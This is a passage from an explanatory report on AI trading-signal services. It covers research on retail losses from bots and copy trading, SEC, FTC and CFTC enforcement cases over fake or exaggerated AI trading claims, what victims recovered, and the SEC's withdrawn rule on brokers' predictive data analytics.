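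That result doesn't support buying a trading bot, though someone selling one could quote it. Most of the bots lost money too, and 823 accounts that made more than $100,000 each took most of the gains. The method also labels accounts as bots based only on activity, which partly sorts winners into the bot category. A person who makes money is more likely to keep trading until she reaches 1,000 trades and is counted as a bot, while one who loses everything in a week stays in the other group.

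Della Vedova's research found that ordinary users picked the right outcome more often than the bots did, but lost money because they bought late and at bad prices. A follower who sees a trading signal twenty minutes after it goes out has the same problem.

Two other estimates of the share of Polymarket traders who lose money seem to conflict. Researchers at the University of Toronto and ESSEC Business School found that about 69 percent of traders had lost money since 2022. Pew Research Center (2026) analysed 11,989 accounts over six weeks in May and June 2026, and the losing accounts in its breakdown add up to 56 percent.

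Part of the gap may come from the length of the period measured. Suppose a trader's average yearly loss is half the yearly volatility of her results. She will lose money in about 60 percent of quarters, 69 percent of years and 84 percent of four-year periods, because good luck has less effect over longer periods. A service that reports "only 55 percent of our users lost money last month" may therefore have users who do as badly as other traders.

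One trader may use several wallets, and a wallet that lost money may have held one side of a bet that its owner hedged in another.

### Why retail investors could also do well in 2025

*How 'dumb money' took over stock markets* (Veiga, 2026), an Associated Press story carried by Fortune in February 2026, gave a much more favorable account of retail investors. It reported that they had beaten two popular index funds in 2025, one tracking the S&P 500 and the other the Nasdaq-100. Veiga doesn't give the margin or the method, or say who did the analysis. The research company Vanda put retail investors' trading in shares and exchange-traded funds at $5.4 trillion for the year, up nearly 47 percent, but that figure doesn't show whether they made a profit.

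The claim could be true even if most people who trade options and CFDs lose money, because it concerns the total amount gained or lost, not the percentage of people who lose. Suppose one investor has $1 million in shares and gains 20 percent, while nine others have $5,000 each and lose 20 percent. Together they gain $191,000, although nine of the ten lose money.

Shareholders can all gain at once, since companies earn profits and become more valuable. In futures and options, one side's gain is the other side's loss, and costs make the total negative. In India, individuals' losses before costs roughly matched the profits of trading firms, foreign funds and other institutions.

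Leverage can turn a good prediction into a loss. Vanda estimated that retail investors bought more than $5 billion of shares over two days in April 2025, when new American tariffs sent the S&P 500 down by more than 10 percent. By late January 2026 the index was at a record high, so those who kept their shares did well. Under ESMA's 2018 limits, a customer who had €1,000 in a CFD account before the fall and used all of it as margin could hold a €20,000 position in the S&P 500. Once the index had fallen by a little over 2.5 percent, he would have lost half his money and the broker would have had to close the position, even if he was right that prices would recover. Someone with €1,000 in an index fund would have been down about €100 and still owned the fund when they did.

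Frequent traders repeatedly pay trading costs that a long-term holder pays only once. In Taiwan, each purchase and sale of a share together cost day traders about 0.4 percent, even with the discounted commission.

The Indian records let us compare futures and options in the same market over the same period. Between April and June 2025, India's Nifty share index rose by about 9 percent. Patankar and Rath found that individuals as a group made about 21 billion rupees on futures in those months and lost 189 billion rupees on options. The rising market helped people who held futures, but it wasn't enough to prevent losses among people buying options that would expire within days.

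The kind of trade a signal service recommends therefore matters to anyone considering a subscription. Subscribers who follow a monthly list of shares to hold without borrowing can do well when the market rises, but most people who make several leveraged trades a day lose money. That comparison doesn't account for any effect of using AI to choose the trades.

### People who copy other traders

Copy-trading platforms are useful to researchers because they record which trades a customer copied. An influencer's tip or a paid alert is harder to study, since a trade that a follower places by hand looks like any other in the broker's records.

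*Prospect Theory for Online Financial Trading* (2014) examined 28.5 million trades in currencies and commodities that 81,300 people made with real money between 2010 and 2012. Copied trades lost more on average than trades people chose for themselves. Another form of copying, which the platform called mirror trading, did better, but its winning trades gained only about 0.18 percent each.

*When Influence Misleads* (2025), a later study of eToro, offers a better comparison. In its data, 119,864 traders, or 73 percent, had mirrored someone else. Their mirrored trades lost 0.61 percent on average, while the trades the same traders chose themselves lost 0.07 percent. On 100 trades of $100 each, that is a loss of $61 for mirrored trades and $7 for self-chosen ones.

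The gap can't come from copiers being less able or less wealthy than other customers, because the same people made both sets of trades. It may still come from differences between the trades. An investor might copy trades in currencies and choose her own in shares, or copy mostly in turbulent months. The comparison also doesn't show what she would have done with the money if she couldn't have copied trades.

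Copying can do worse than the original trader's record for a simple mechanical reason, which *Beyond Profit Rankings* (2026) sets out for Polymarket. Sellers offer contracts at various prices, and the first buyer gets the cheapest. Suppose 100 contracts are on offer at 50 cents and another 100 at 52 cents, and the event has a 51 percent chance of happening. The lead trader buys the first hundred and can expect to gain a cent on each. The follower gets the second hundred and can expect to lose a cent on each. They made the same correct judgement, and only one of them should profit from it. (If sellers quickly offer more contracts at 50 cents, the follower loses nothing by being second.)

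The researchers also tested copying in October 2026. Simulated copying gained about $44, while copying with real money lost about $3. This difference doesn't show that followers get worse prices, because each version lost roughly $3.20 in the 18 trades that both completed. The simulated profit came from other trades, mostly larger ones. The test covered only ten days of small trades, so it can't establish much either way.

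*The Limits of Behavioral Early Warning for Copy-Trading Blow-Ups* (2026), a study of the crypto exchange Hyperliquid, points out that when a lead trader's account collapses, so does the position of everyone copying it. Platforms sell risk scores on the theory that a trader's behaviour deteriorates before the losses come, perhaps because he borrows more or no longer uses stop-loss orders. According to the study, hardly anyone had properly tested this theory on real accounts.

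The Taiwanese results suggest that copying the best day traders could work in principle, because the top 500 kept making money the following year. But their profit was 0.38 percent a day, so a follower whose prices were worse by that much would have made nothing.

### Which losses does the signal cause?

In the year to March 2026, 87.7 percent of traders in Indian options lost money. If 88 percent of a signal service's subscribers lost money on these options, that figure alone would not show that the service caused their losses, because they might have lost just as much without it.

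Comparing subscribers with other traders is unreliable for the same reason as comparing AI users with non-users. Indian data on automated trading illustrate the problem. About 15 percent of individuals had at least one trade flagged as algorithmic in the year to March 2026. Over two years, people with a flagged trade accounted for about 30 percent of individuals' losses before costs. These figures don't establish that bots lose money, because the flag also covers positions that a broker's system closed automatically at the end of the day. One flagged trade is also enough to put someone in the algorithmic group, so the group is more likely to include people who trade often, and they tend to lose more. Patankar and Rath warn that the flag overstates real algorithmic trading by individuals, and that their study as a whole doesn't establish causes.

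The cleanest way to measure the harm would be to assign access to the signals by lottery. If 1,000 people with $5,000 accounts applied to a service that costs $99 a month, and the service admitted 500 at random, the two groups should differ only in their access to the signals. After a year, researchers would compare the average change in each group's money, including people who ignored the signals or closed their accounts.

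| If those turned away | and those admitted | the signals' effect on trading is | and with the $1,188 fee it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| lose $500 | lose $700 | −$200 | −$1,388 |
| lose $1,000 | lose $700 | +$300 | −$888 |
| gain $500 in an index fund | lose $700 | −$1,200 | −$2,388 |

The subscribers lose the same $700 in all three rows, so we can't measure how much harm the signals did from their accounts alone. In the second row the signals help, but by less than they cost. The third row matters most for beginners. If an advertisement persuades someone to move savings out of an index fund, the harm includes the gain they gave up.

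Sellers have little reason to run such a lottery. Without one, researchers could compare the change in subscribers' results after they joined with the change over the same months among non-subscribers who traded similar products in similar amounts. But if people tend to subscribe after an unusually bad run, their results would probably have improved anyway, and the comparison would make the service look better than it is. If they subscribe after a lucky run, the return to normal would bias the comparison against the service.

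Either study would need the broker's records, a list of subscribers and the exact time of every signal. Researchers could also use these data to find out why subscribers lost money. Pricing each trade at the moment the signal went out would show whether the advice was any good. The gap between that price and the one the subscriber got would measure the cost of delay. If subscribers began to trade more often or borrow more after joining, the extra losses would count against the service even if its signals were no worse than their own ideas.

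### Harms that the records leave out

Loss figures usually include trading costs but leave out what people paid for training or trading advice. Chague and Giovannetti note that the 9.9 billion reais in losses excludes Brazilians' spending on courses, platforms and training materials.

The records also don't show where the money came from. ESMA's formula ignores deposits and withdrawals, so a person who lost €2,000 of savings and one who lost €2,000 borrowed on a credit card are counted the same way. ESMA requires brokers to absorb any CFD loss beyond the money in the account, so customers don't end up owing the broker, but those who traded with borrowed money can still owe their lender.

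Debt is a realistic worry because many of these traders earn little. In India, about three-quarters of traders with income data declared less than 500,000 rupees a year, and they bore 53 percent of the losses. Those shares imply that their average loss was a little lower than the average for all traders, which would put it at roughly 80,000 rupees. That is about two months' income for someone at the top of the bracket.

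Fraudsters can also target people who have already lost money. In a recovery scam, they offer to get the money back for an upfront fee. Similarly, a seller of worthless signals can offer a "better" model to customers who lost money on the last one. Broker records would show losses from trading on the second model but not the recovery fee, and money stolen through a sham platform may never appear in them, because nobody placed a trade.

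## What enforcement cases reveal about AI trading claims

Regulators can demand a seller's bank statements and internal messages, so their case files can show where customers' deposits went, who chose the trades and whether any AI existed. But most of these files give only one side. A complaint contains a regulator's allegations. In a settled SEC order, the firm usually consents without admitting or denying the findings, and a default judgment means the defendant never contested the case.

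The cases treat AI-washing as ordinary fraud or false advertising, under laws much older than the products. The regulator has to show theft or a false, misleading or unsupported statement, but not that the signals were worthless. The case files therefore contain much more evidence about what sellers claimed than about how well their signals worked.

### Signal groups with a fake exchange behind them

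The SEC's *Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2025), filed in Colorado on December 22, gives the most detailed account of a fake AI signal service. The SEC alleges that the defendants, four WhatsApp investment clubs and three crypto trading platforms, including Morocoin, took at least $14 million from American retail investors between January 2024 and January 2025.

The clubs recruited through social media advertisements, some of which used deepfakes (realistic AI-generated videos) of prominent finance professionals. People who responded joined a WhatsApp group, where a "professor" commented on the economy and shares, and an "assistant" dealt with members day to day. Both sent out trade recommendations that supposedly came from AI-generated signals. Some members posted screenshots of winning trades and praised the signals' accuracy. At least some of the screenshots appear to have come from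 people working for the scheme.

Once the professors and assistants had gained members' trust, they recommended crypto and sent members to Morocoin or one of two similar platforms, Berge and Cirkor. No trading took place on these platforms, and the assets customers thought they were trading did not exist outside the scheme. The sites displayed real-time crypto prices and a balance for each customer. Customers paid by bank transfer, in crypto, or in cash that a courier collected, and the same amount then appeared in their accounts. When they entered the trades the professor recommended, their accounts showed gains and losses.

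The professors then promoted "security token offerings", which they compared to a company's first sale of shares to the public and called the best way to earn more or win back earlier losses. The three companies that supposedly issued the tokens did not exist. One professor claimed that his AI program valued a satellite business called SatCommTech at $20 billion, which would give buyers at least 20 times their money. An investor who believed he had put in $1 million, including about $215,000 borrowed through Morocoin, saw his balance grow to about $28 million. Nobody had lent him the money, but the platform could now demand repayment.

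When customers tried to withdraw, the platforms required them to repay the loans with money from outside their accounts. The platforms also announced that the SEC was investigating them and would freeze all accounts for about three years. They said customers had ten days to get their money out and could pay a fee to speed this up. Both the loans and the investigations were fictitious. Nobody who paid was able to withdraw, and the platforms eventually cut customers off.

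The SEC attributes most of the losses to deposits for the token offerings and to these fees. The signals served mainly to build trust, so a member who tested the early tips and found them accurate would have been no safer. By December 2025 the agency had traced $7.4 million in crypto from 57 investors and $6.6 million in ordinary currency from 26. Some investors may have paid in both, so the total was between 57 and 83 people, and their average loss was between $169,000 and $246,000.

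When it announced the case, the SEC (2025) warned investors never to rely solely on group chats and advised them to check sellers' backgrounds on Investor.gov. This is good advice, but a check can mislead someone who doesn't know what a filing or registration means. One of the clubs, AI Investment Education Foundation, had filed a form with the SEC in June 2024 as an "exempt reporting adviser", a category for advisers that report to the agency without registering. The SEC later alleged that the form contained false statements. Berge sent customers its registrations as a company and as a money services business, but neither showed that the business was legitimate.

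The SEC brought several similar cases in the autumn of 2026, all of them still allegations. *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (Romero, 2026) describes Cryptoaiml, a supposed AI platform whose operators allegedly impersonated advisers at the financial firms Raymond James and Citadel Securities and used bogus signals sent through WhatsApp groups to take $12.5 million from more than 300 investors. A second alleged scheme, TSAI Capital, brought the total to at least $15.3 million, according to IBTimes UK's *Fake SEC Credentials and AI Trading Bots Allegedly Tricked Investors* (2026).

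A much larger case followed on October 29, against BG Wealth Sharing and DSJ Exchange. *SEC alleges fake hedge fund forged seals to steal $130M* (Romero, 2026) reports that they raised more than $130 million from tens of thousands of people with bogus AI signals, forged SEC certificates and a promise of 60 percent a month. At that rate, $1,000 would grow to about $281,000 in a year. The average loss would be about $6,500 if there were 20,000 investors, and lower if there were more. Such schemes can therefore make money from small deposits as well as from life savings.

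### Bots that traded little of the money

Nathan Fuller of Cypress, Texas, offered investors a share of the profits from trading bots. On May 28, 2026, the SEC (2026) charged him with raising about $12.3 million from about 150 people through false statements. The investors lived in nine states and two foreign countries, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC sues Texas man over alleged $12.3 million AI crypto scheme* (2026). Fuller allegedly told them that his AI bots would carry out high-frequency arbitrage, buying crypto on one exchange and selling it moments later on another at a slightly higher price. He also allegedly made false guarantees of profits above 100 percent in as little as 21 days and falsely claimed that the FDIC, the federal deposit insurer, covered their money.

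The SEC alleges that the bots "did not function as represented", which leaves open whether they could trade at all. Fuller allegedly spent at least $6.2 million on personal expenses and about $5.5 million on Ponzi-like payments, in which earlier investors receive later investors' money as if it were profit. Together these make up 95 percent of what he raised, so even if the bots could trade, he had only about $600,000 to trade with.

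Ponzi-like payments also defeat the common precaution of making a small deposit and withdrawing it with the profit to check that a service is genuine. This test would expose a platform that blocks all withdrawals, but not a scheme that pays early investors out of new deposits.

The South African company Mirror Trading International (MTI) ran a similar scheme on a far larger scale. From May 2018 to March 2021, it falsely claimed to trade currencies with a proprietary "bot" (FX News Group, *CFTC secures $1.7bn Court order against Mirror Trading International Proprietary Limited*). MTI took in nearly 30,000 bitcoin from at least 23,000 people in the United States, according to Johnson (2023) in *Statement of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson Regarding CFTC Consent Order*. The court found that MTI's chief executive, Cornelius Steynberg, who did not defend the case, traded only a small portion of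 the bitcoin, at a loss, and misappropriated the rest (judgment quoted in BehindMLM, *CFTC secures $3.4 bill def. judgment against MTI’s Steynberg*).

The defendant in the CFTC's $3.4 billion bitcoin case had claimed profits of 10 percent a month and only one losing day, according to Blockworks' *CFTC Fines Forex Fraudster $3.4B in Its Largest Ever Bitcoin Case*. A buyer could have rejected that record without knowing anything about the bot, because even a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 3, which would be extraordinary, loses money on more than 40 percent of days.

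Sellers can also start making claims about AI after losing money in real trading. The CFTC (2023) sued the operators of a currency fund, TTT, for fraudulently soliciting more than $5 million. The operators allegedly lost over $3 million in leveraged trading and then falsely assured participants that AI-based trading could recover it.

### Advisers that overstated their AI

The SEC's first AI-washing cases against investment advisers involved real firms that exaggerated what their technology did. The SEC announced settlements with Delphia and Global Predictions in March 2024 and with Rimar Capital that October.

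| Firm | Claim about AI | What the SEC found | Main provisions | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia | Its AI used clients' personal data to predict which companies would do well | It had not used clients' data to pick investments | Advisers Act, sections 206(2) and 206(4); Marketing Rule | Censure and a $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor", with AI-driven forecasts | It had not used AI to make recommendations | The same | Censure and a $175,000 penalty |
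| Rimar Capital | Its AI platform traded shares and crypto, among other products | It had no trading application when it raised money, and never a platform for shares or crypto | Securities Act, section 17(a); Exchange Act, section 10(b); Advisers Act, sections 206(1) and 206(2) | Censure, $310,000 in penalties on two people, and an industry bar for one of them |

Section 206(1) covers deliberate or reckless fraud on clients, while section 206(2) also covers careless misstatements. According to Mayer Brown's *Securities and Exchange Commission Brings First Enforcement Actions Over “AI-Washing”* (2024), the SEC charged Delphia and Global Predictions under 206(2) and 206(4), so it did not have to prove that either firm meant to deceive anyone. The two other statutes in Rimar's case cover fraud in selling securities, and they applied because Rimar was also selling investments in its own business.

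Delphia's false claim about using client data seems to have begun as a plan to do so. It collected clients' banking, credit card, shopping and social media data and tried to build a model to turn them into investment recommendations, according to Davis Polk's *Investment Management & Funds Regulatory Update* (2024). The model never worked. Delphia admitted to SEC examiners in 2021 that it had not used the data for recommendations, and it took some corrective steps. But until 2023 it kept telling investors that their data powered its algorithm. The Logic (2024) reported that Andrew Peek, Delphia's chief executive, called the SEC's announcement of the charges "a marketing stunt".

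Global Predictions also made the exaggerated claim that its models beat the International Monetary Fund's forecasts by 34 percent. It did not specify what the figure measured or keep records to support it. It also presented hypothetical performance to a mass audience, which the Marketing Rule restricts. The SEC (2024) found that the firm had advertised a tax-saving service it did not offer.

The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2024) describes how Itai Liptz, who ran Rimar, and Clifford Boro, a director of its parent company, raised $3.7 million from 45 investors. Some of their presentations listed a return of 46 percent a year since 2015, although the firm did not exist until 2020. The figures came from separate companies overseas.

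Rimar also advertised three months of "actual" client returns from late 2022: −3.22, 20.55 and 5.91 percent. The figures appear to have come from a single account in the firm's own name rather than from client accounts. An accounting firm had checked that account and calculated its returns before fees, but Rimar presented them as returns after fees. A buyer who sees "independently verified" needs to know which accounts the verifier examined and whether the returns are before or after fees.

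An outsider could have caught some of these exaggerations by checking the public form on which advisers must state the assets they manage. Global Predictions reported none while advertising more than $6 billion on its platform. Rimar reported about $4 million in March 2023 but had claimed $16 million to $20 million to investors. The form would not have shown whether either firm's AI worked, and customers had no practical way to check. Delphia's customers could not check its AI either, though the AI was central to what the firm claimed.

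None of the three cases depended on showing that clients got bad advice. Delphia's clients might have earned the same returns if the AI had existed.

### Alerts sold with unproven earnings claims

The FTC's case against RagingBull, which did not involve AI, set the pattern for charges against sellers of trade alerts. RagingBull sold more than 30 services, and in many of them a "guru" sent subscribers real-time alerts of his own trades. According to the FTC, its advertisements promised that subscribers could quickly double or triple their accounts, and featured customers who claimed gains such as $500 in 15 minutes.

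The FTC alleged in its *Second Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, and Other Relief* (2022) that RagingBull had taken more than $197 million from consumers in three years. RagingBull conceded in the fine print on its websites that it did not verify the testimonials or track whether customers made money, so the FTC argued that the company had no basis for its earnings claims. RagingBull called the FTC's claims "baseless", according to FOX Business' *Raging Bull customers see $2.4M in refunds*, but settled in 2022.

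The settlement prohibits RagingBull from making earnings claims without written evidence that the results are typical for customers. A guru's own profits would not meet this standard, even if they were real, because followers buy later and at different prices. A signal seller would need data from customers' accounts, which few collect.

WealthPress comes closer to an AI signal service, because it advertised a tool that a seller today would probably call AI. It offered at least 85 services over the years, each supposedly run by an expert who had developed a profitable algorithm or strategy. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023) quotes the expert behind Blitz Alerts, who claimed that "world-class programmers" had built him a tool to identify trades in advance. He also said viewers could potentially make $24,840 a week with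 no knowledge of markets. The FTC alleged that he had not hired any such programmers and that, for many services, WealthPress chose the trades itself with little or no help from the expert.

Many of the winning trades in the advertisements were also fictional. WealthPress allegedly searched old prices for large moves and then pretended its services had predicted them. One supposed trade on the retailer Nordstrom returned more than 400 percent overnight, but it predated the launch of Blitz Alerts. Such examples are easy to find in hindsight. Even if only one share in 10,000 offered an option trade with a 400 percent gain on a given day, a seller searching 3,000 shares over 250 trading days would have 75 examples a year to choose from.

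WealthPress also published disclaimers, including the usual warning about past performance. Kelley Drye's *Two Firsts for FTC Civil Penalty Enforcement* notes that the FTC thought they could not correct the impression left by the earnings claims. The FTC announced that WealthPress had settled and would pay more than $1.2 million for refunds and a $500,000 civil penalty.

The largest case in this group concerned IM Mastery Academy, which sold trading courses and recruited customers to sell them to others. The FTC and the state of Nevada sued in May 2025, alleging that false or baseless earnings claims had helped the company take in more than $1.2 billion since 2018. The main defendants agreed in May 2026 to surrender assets worth nearly $90 million, including eight luxury homes, 19 cars and a yacht. They may no longer sell trading training or investment opportunities.

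DLA Piper (2026) counted three FTC cases about deceptive AI marketing between April 2025 and February 2026, against Workado, Growth Cave and Air AI. None of these companies sold trading signals, but the charges against Air AI included making unfounded claims about what buyers would earn. The FTC later announced a settlement that bans the company from marketing business opportunities. The agency could bring a similar charge about earnings claims against a seller who promises profits from AI signals.

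### What victims got back

Victims have recovered little in the cases where the amounts are known. Several of the schemes ran for years before a regulator acted.

| Case | Start | First suit or order | Money taken | Money for victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RagingBull | Company formed in 2014 | December 2020 | Over $197 million in three years | Nearly $2.4 million |
| IM Mastery Academy | 2018 or earlier | May 2025 | Over $1.2 billion | Defendants expected to give up over $100 million |
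| MTI | May 2018 | June 2022 | About $1.7 billion in bitcoin | $1.7 billion ordered, but recovery uncertain |
| Rimar Capital | May 2022 | October 2024 | $3.7 million | $310,000 |
| Fuller | October 2022 | May 2026 | $12.3 million | SEC seeks repayment |
| Morocoin and others | January 2024 | December 2025 | At least $14 million | SEC seeks repayment |

RagingBull's customers got back about 1.2 percent of what the FTC alleged the company had taken. The FTC sent 9,862 payments, averaging about $243, for services that cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. WealthPress refunds went to 19,857 people, according to the FTC, an average of a little over $60 each. Both sets of refunds were for money paid to the sellers and did not cover losses from following the trades.

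In the Rimar case, the SEC collected $310,000 in penalties from Liptz and Boro and will distribute it to the people who invested in the business, returning about 8 percent of what they put in. The SEC's *Order Approving Plan of Distribution* (2026) approved the plan more than 18 months after the settlement. The plan covers losses on those investments, but not any losses they had as trading clients. Liptz also owed $213,611 for personal spending and interest, but the SEC let him offset all of it against money he had advanced to the firms.

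The size of a judgment is a poor guide to what victims will receive. The order against IM Mastery's main defendants was for $795.8 million, but they must pay less than an eighth of that unless they lied about their finances. Earlier orders against five other defendants totaled $118.5 million, of which they would pay $13 million, according to Truth in Advertising's *IM Mastery Academy ‘Ringleaders’ Settle Government Charges* (2025). In the MTI case, the CFTC's *Federal Court Orders South African CEO to Pay Over $3.4 Billion* (2023) announced $1.73 billion in restitution and an equal civil penalty, the largest in the agency's history. PYMNTS reported that the CFTC cautioned that victims might not recover their money because the wrongdoers might be unable to pay.

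Investors recover little of their money, partly because operators move it quickly. Morocoin's operators allegedly used at least 27 American bank accounts to collect and move deposits, and sent the money overseas. All seven defendants in that case are companies, and all had been dissolved or were in delinquent status by the time the SEC sued. An injunction against a defunct company does little to stop the people behind it from registering another.

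A gap in the FTC's powers also protected some sellers' profits. The agency had long used section 13(b) of the FTC Act to obtain refunds in court, but in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court ruled that the section does not authorise them. Kyle Dennis, one of RagingBull's gurus, allegedly made more than $13.6 million personally. The ruling prevented the FTC from seeking any of that money for refunds, and its 2020 lawsuit against him ended with a ban on unsupported earnings claims.

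The FTC has partly worked around this by sending companies notices listing practices it has already found unlawful. A company that knowingly engages in them afterwards can face civil penalties. WealthPress received its notice in October 2021 and became the first company to pay such a penalty over money-making claims. But the FTC needs a name and address to send a notice, so it can't use this method against an anonymous Telegram channel.

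### Do the cases deter other sellers?

In the five years before the amended complaint, companies belonging to RagingBull's two founders received over $48 million from it, according to the FTC. The $2.425 million settlement was about 5 percent of that. Lawyers' fees and lost business would add to the cost, but a seller who compared only the payments and the settlement could conclude that a similar business was worth running even if he expected to be caught.

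Bans may deter people with careers to protect. Liptz must wait five years before he can apply to return to the securities industry, which probably matters more to him than his $250,000 penalty. Bans may do less to deter the operators of a fake exchange, who have no licence.

The timing of another case suggests that they carry on regardless. In November 2026 the SEC charged eight Colorado entities with taking more than $37 million through fake advisers, each paired with a fake crypto platform, much as in the Morocoin case. EconoTimes' *SEC charges eight entities over alleged $37 million crypto fraud* dates the alleged scheme from August 2024 to May 2026, so it continued for about five months after the SEC sued Morocoin in the same state. We can't tell from one case how many other people the lawsuit discouraged, because there is no record of the schemes they decided not to start.

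Regulators bring cases late partly because investors complain late. An investor whose screen shows a profit of $25 million has no reason to complain until she tries to withdraw it, and by then the operators may be closing the scheme. The SEC sued Morocoin about eleven months after the alleged fraud ended, and Fuller nearly two years after his did. These lawsuits came too late to warn the people who lost money in those schemes, but they can help others recognise similar ones.

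### New priorities at the SEC and CFTC

Paul Atkins became chairman of the SEC in April 2025. Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes his enforcement policy as "quality over quantity", with a focus on fraud and market manipulation. The headline enforcement numbers fell, and the enforcement division changed directors for the second time in less than a year.

The SEC's AI cases fit this description. Under Atkins's predecessor, Gary Gensler, the agency pursued Delphia, Global Predictions and Rimar, real firms that made false claims. Since December 2025, it has alleged outright theft in its cases against Morocoin, Fuller, Cryptoaiml and BG Wealth. There are too few cases to prove that policy caused the change, and fake platforms may have become more common. The law under which the SEC charged Delphia still applies, but a similar firm may now be a lower priority.

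Investor losses are a reasonable argument for that order of priorities. The investors the SEC traced in the Morocoin case lost at least $169,000 each on average, while its findings against Delphia did not depend on clients losing anything. But these priorities give less protection to customers of a registered firm that falsely claims to use AI and charges them for it. These customers may each lose only a few hundred dollars a year, and they are even less likely than the SEC to discover the lie.

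The focus on manipulation also has exceptions. On March 31, 2026, the SEC dropped five cases against crypto companies that it had accused of wash trading, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for March 2026* (2026). Wash traders trade with themselves to make an asset look popular. This can trigger signals that rely on trading volume and lead followers to buy a token that few others want.

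The CFTC made a similar change in 2025. Paul Weiss' *CFTC Enforcement 2025 Year in Review* reports that the agency prioritized fraud, manipulation and direct harm to retail customers, merged nine enforcement task forces into two, and closed about half of its open enforcement matters. The focus on retail fraud could help buyers of AI signals if the agency keeps enough staff to pursue it.

### Harm that never becomes a case

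Enforcement cases can't show how common the harm is, because regulators choose which sellers to investigate and nobody knows how many sellers there are. Suppose 1,000 services sell AI signals. Fifty steal deposits, 250 make false claims, and 700 are truthful but sell signals with no value. If regulators sue ten of the thieves and five of the sellers who make false claims, two-thirds of the cases will involve theft, although thieves run only 5 percent of the services. The same ten theft cases could come from a market with 500 thieves.

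The number of cases depends on enforcement policy too, so it can fall even when just as many people are losing money. Victim counts are also incomplete. The SEC's loss figures for Morocoin cover only the investors it had identified by the time it sued, and some people who lost money may have been too embarrassed to report it.

The sellers who attract attention have often mistreated customers in ways unrelated to their signals. Fake platforms block withdrawals. RagingBull's customers complained of long waits when they tried to cancel. According to the FTC, so many WealthPress customers asked for refunds or disputed charges that Mastercard put the company on a list of problematic merchants. Customers who can cancel with one click have much less to complain about, even if the signals are just as bad.

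Suppose a seller advertises a model that picks one share a day and says he has no evidence that it beats the market. He charges $50 a month and sends everyone the same picks, so 500 subscribers bring in $300,000 a year. He hasn't lied, stolen anything or made an earnings claim, and the publisher exclusion may exempt him from registration. A subscriber who loses money will probably blame the market, and she has no grounds for a fraud claim.

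Few sellers are that candid, but many can get nearly the same protection by leaving out facts. The seller in the earlier example, who opened 20 channels with coin-toss signals and deleted all but the luckiest, can truthfully report the remaining channel's win rate. The FTC could still call this deceptive, because buyers would take the figure as evidence of skill. But investigators would need a reason to look into the seller, and to prove deception they would have to find out about the 19 deleted channels.

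A clean disciplinary record is therefore weak evidence that a signal service is any good. The seller may simply have paid out withdrawals, avoided specific promises and drawn too few complaints to attract a regulator's attention.

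## Proposed and existing rules on predictive technology at brokers

Fraud law does little to stop a broker that earns money on every trade from building an app that learns how to make customers trade more, as long as the broker does not lie. In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule against this kind of conflict of interest, but it withdrew the proposal two years later, so older conduct rules still govern brokers' software.

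### What the SEC proposed

The SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023) proposed a rule on technology, including AI, that predicts or steers investors' behaviour. The rule would have applied to all brokers and to investment advisers that were registered with the SEC or required to be. Its scope depended on three definitions.

"Covered technology" meant any algorithm, model or similar method that "optimizes for, predicts, guides, forecasts, or directs investment-related behaviors or outcomes". This would include a language model that recommends shares, or a spreadsheet that uses past correlations to suggest how to divide money between shares and bonds, but not a web page that only displays an account balance.

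"Investor interaction" meant almost any communication with an investor, as well as trading on the investor's behalf. The definition deliberately included messages that aren't recommendations, such as game-like prompts and email alerts about shares on a watch list. A chatbot that gives a branch's opening hours would be exempt, but not one that answers questions about whether to buy a share.

A "conflict of interest" existed whenever the technology took an interest of the firm or its staff into account, however little weight it gave that interest. One such factor among thousands was enough. But the firm didn't have to remove every conflict. It had to:

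1. Examine each covered technology that it used with investors or might foreseeably use, and test it before launch, before any material change and periodically afterwards.
2. Decide whether any conflict put the firm's interest ahead of investors' interests.
3. If so, promptly eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect.
4. Keep records of the tests and decisions, and review its written policies at least once a year.

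A robo-adviser, a service that manages money by algorithm, might steer clients into its own funds when cheaper ones are available. The firm could eliminate the conflict by deleting the data that identifies its own funds. Or it could keep the data and neutralise the effect by weighting low costs and good risk-adjusted returns heavily enough that the software no longer favoured its funds. If a firm couldn't tell whether a "black box" model favoured it, the SEC expected it to assume that the model did.

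A firm could ignore a conflict that existed only because it wanted people to open accounts. That exception did not cover pushing customers into options or trading with borrowed money.

Firms could not comply through disclosure alone, which was a large change. The SEC argued that some technologies are too complex for a firm to explain well enough for customers to give informed consent, and that software can spread a conflict of interest faster than firms can disclose it. It also said disclosure may not help when the problem is psychological rather than a lack of information.

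The SEC cited its earlier case against Charles Schwab. The broker had advertised robo-adviser portfolios with no fee, but allegedly kept a preset share of clients' money in cash, which earned revenue for an affiliate. That case was about what Schwab had failed to disclose, whereas the proposed rule would have required Schwab to examine the cash setting.

### A notification that makes customers trade

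Suppose a broker charges no commission but receives 50 cents from the trading firm that executes each order. It tests two weekly app notifications on 100,000 customers each. Customers sent "See how your portfolio did this week" make 2,000 trades, while those sent "A stock you follow is moving fast" make 5,000. The software is designed only to maximise trades, so it learns to send the second message. With a million customers, this produces 30,000 extra trades a week, or about 1.56 million a year, and earns the broker an extra $780,000 a year.

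If each extra trade costs the customer $1 through the spread, customers pay $1.56 million a year in total, or an average of $1.56 each. But if one customer in 50 makes all the extra trades, each of those customers pays $78, plus whatever they lose on bad trades.

Under the proposal, the software would be covered technology because it optimises for trading, and the notification would be an investor interaction even though it recommends nothing. The number of trades is a proxy for the broker's revenue, which creates a conflict of interest. The broker could test whether the conflict puts its interests ahead of the investor's by running the software with and without the trading goal and comparing the messages. If the software sends the "moving fast" message only when it has the trading goal, the broker would have to address the conflict.

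A broker could eliminate the conflict by giving the software a different goal, or by earning its money in a way that doesn't depend on trading. Setting the software to maximise the time customers spend in the app would not be enough if that time serves as a proxy for trades. The broker could instead neutralise the conflict by making the software give more weight to customers' results after costs.

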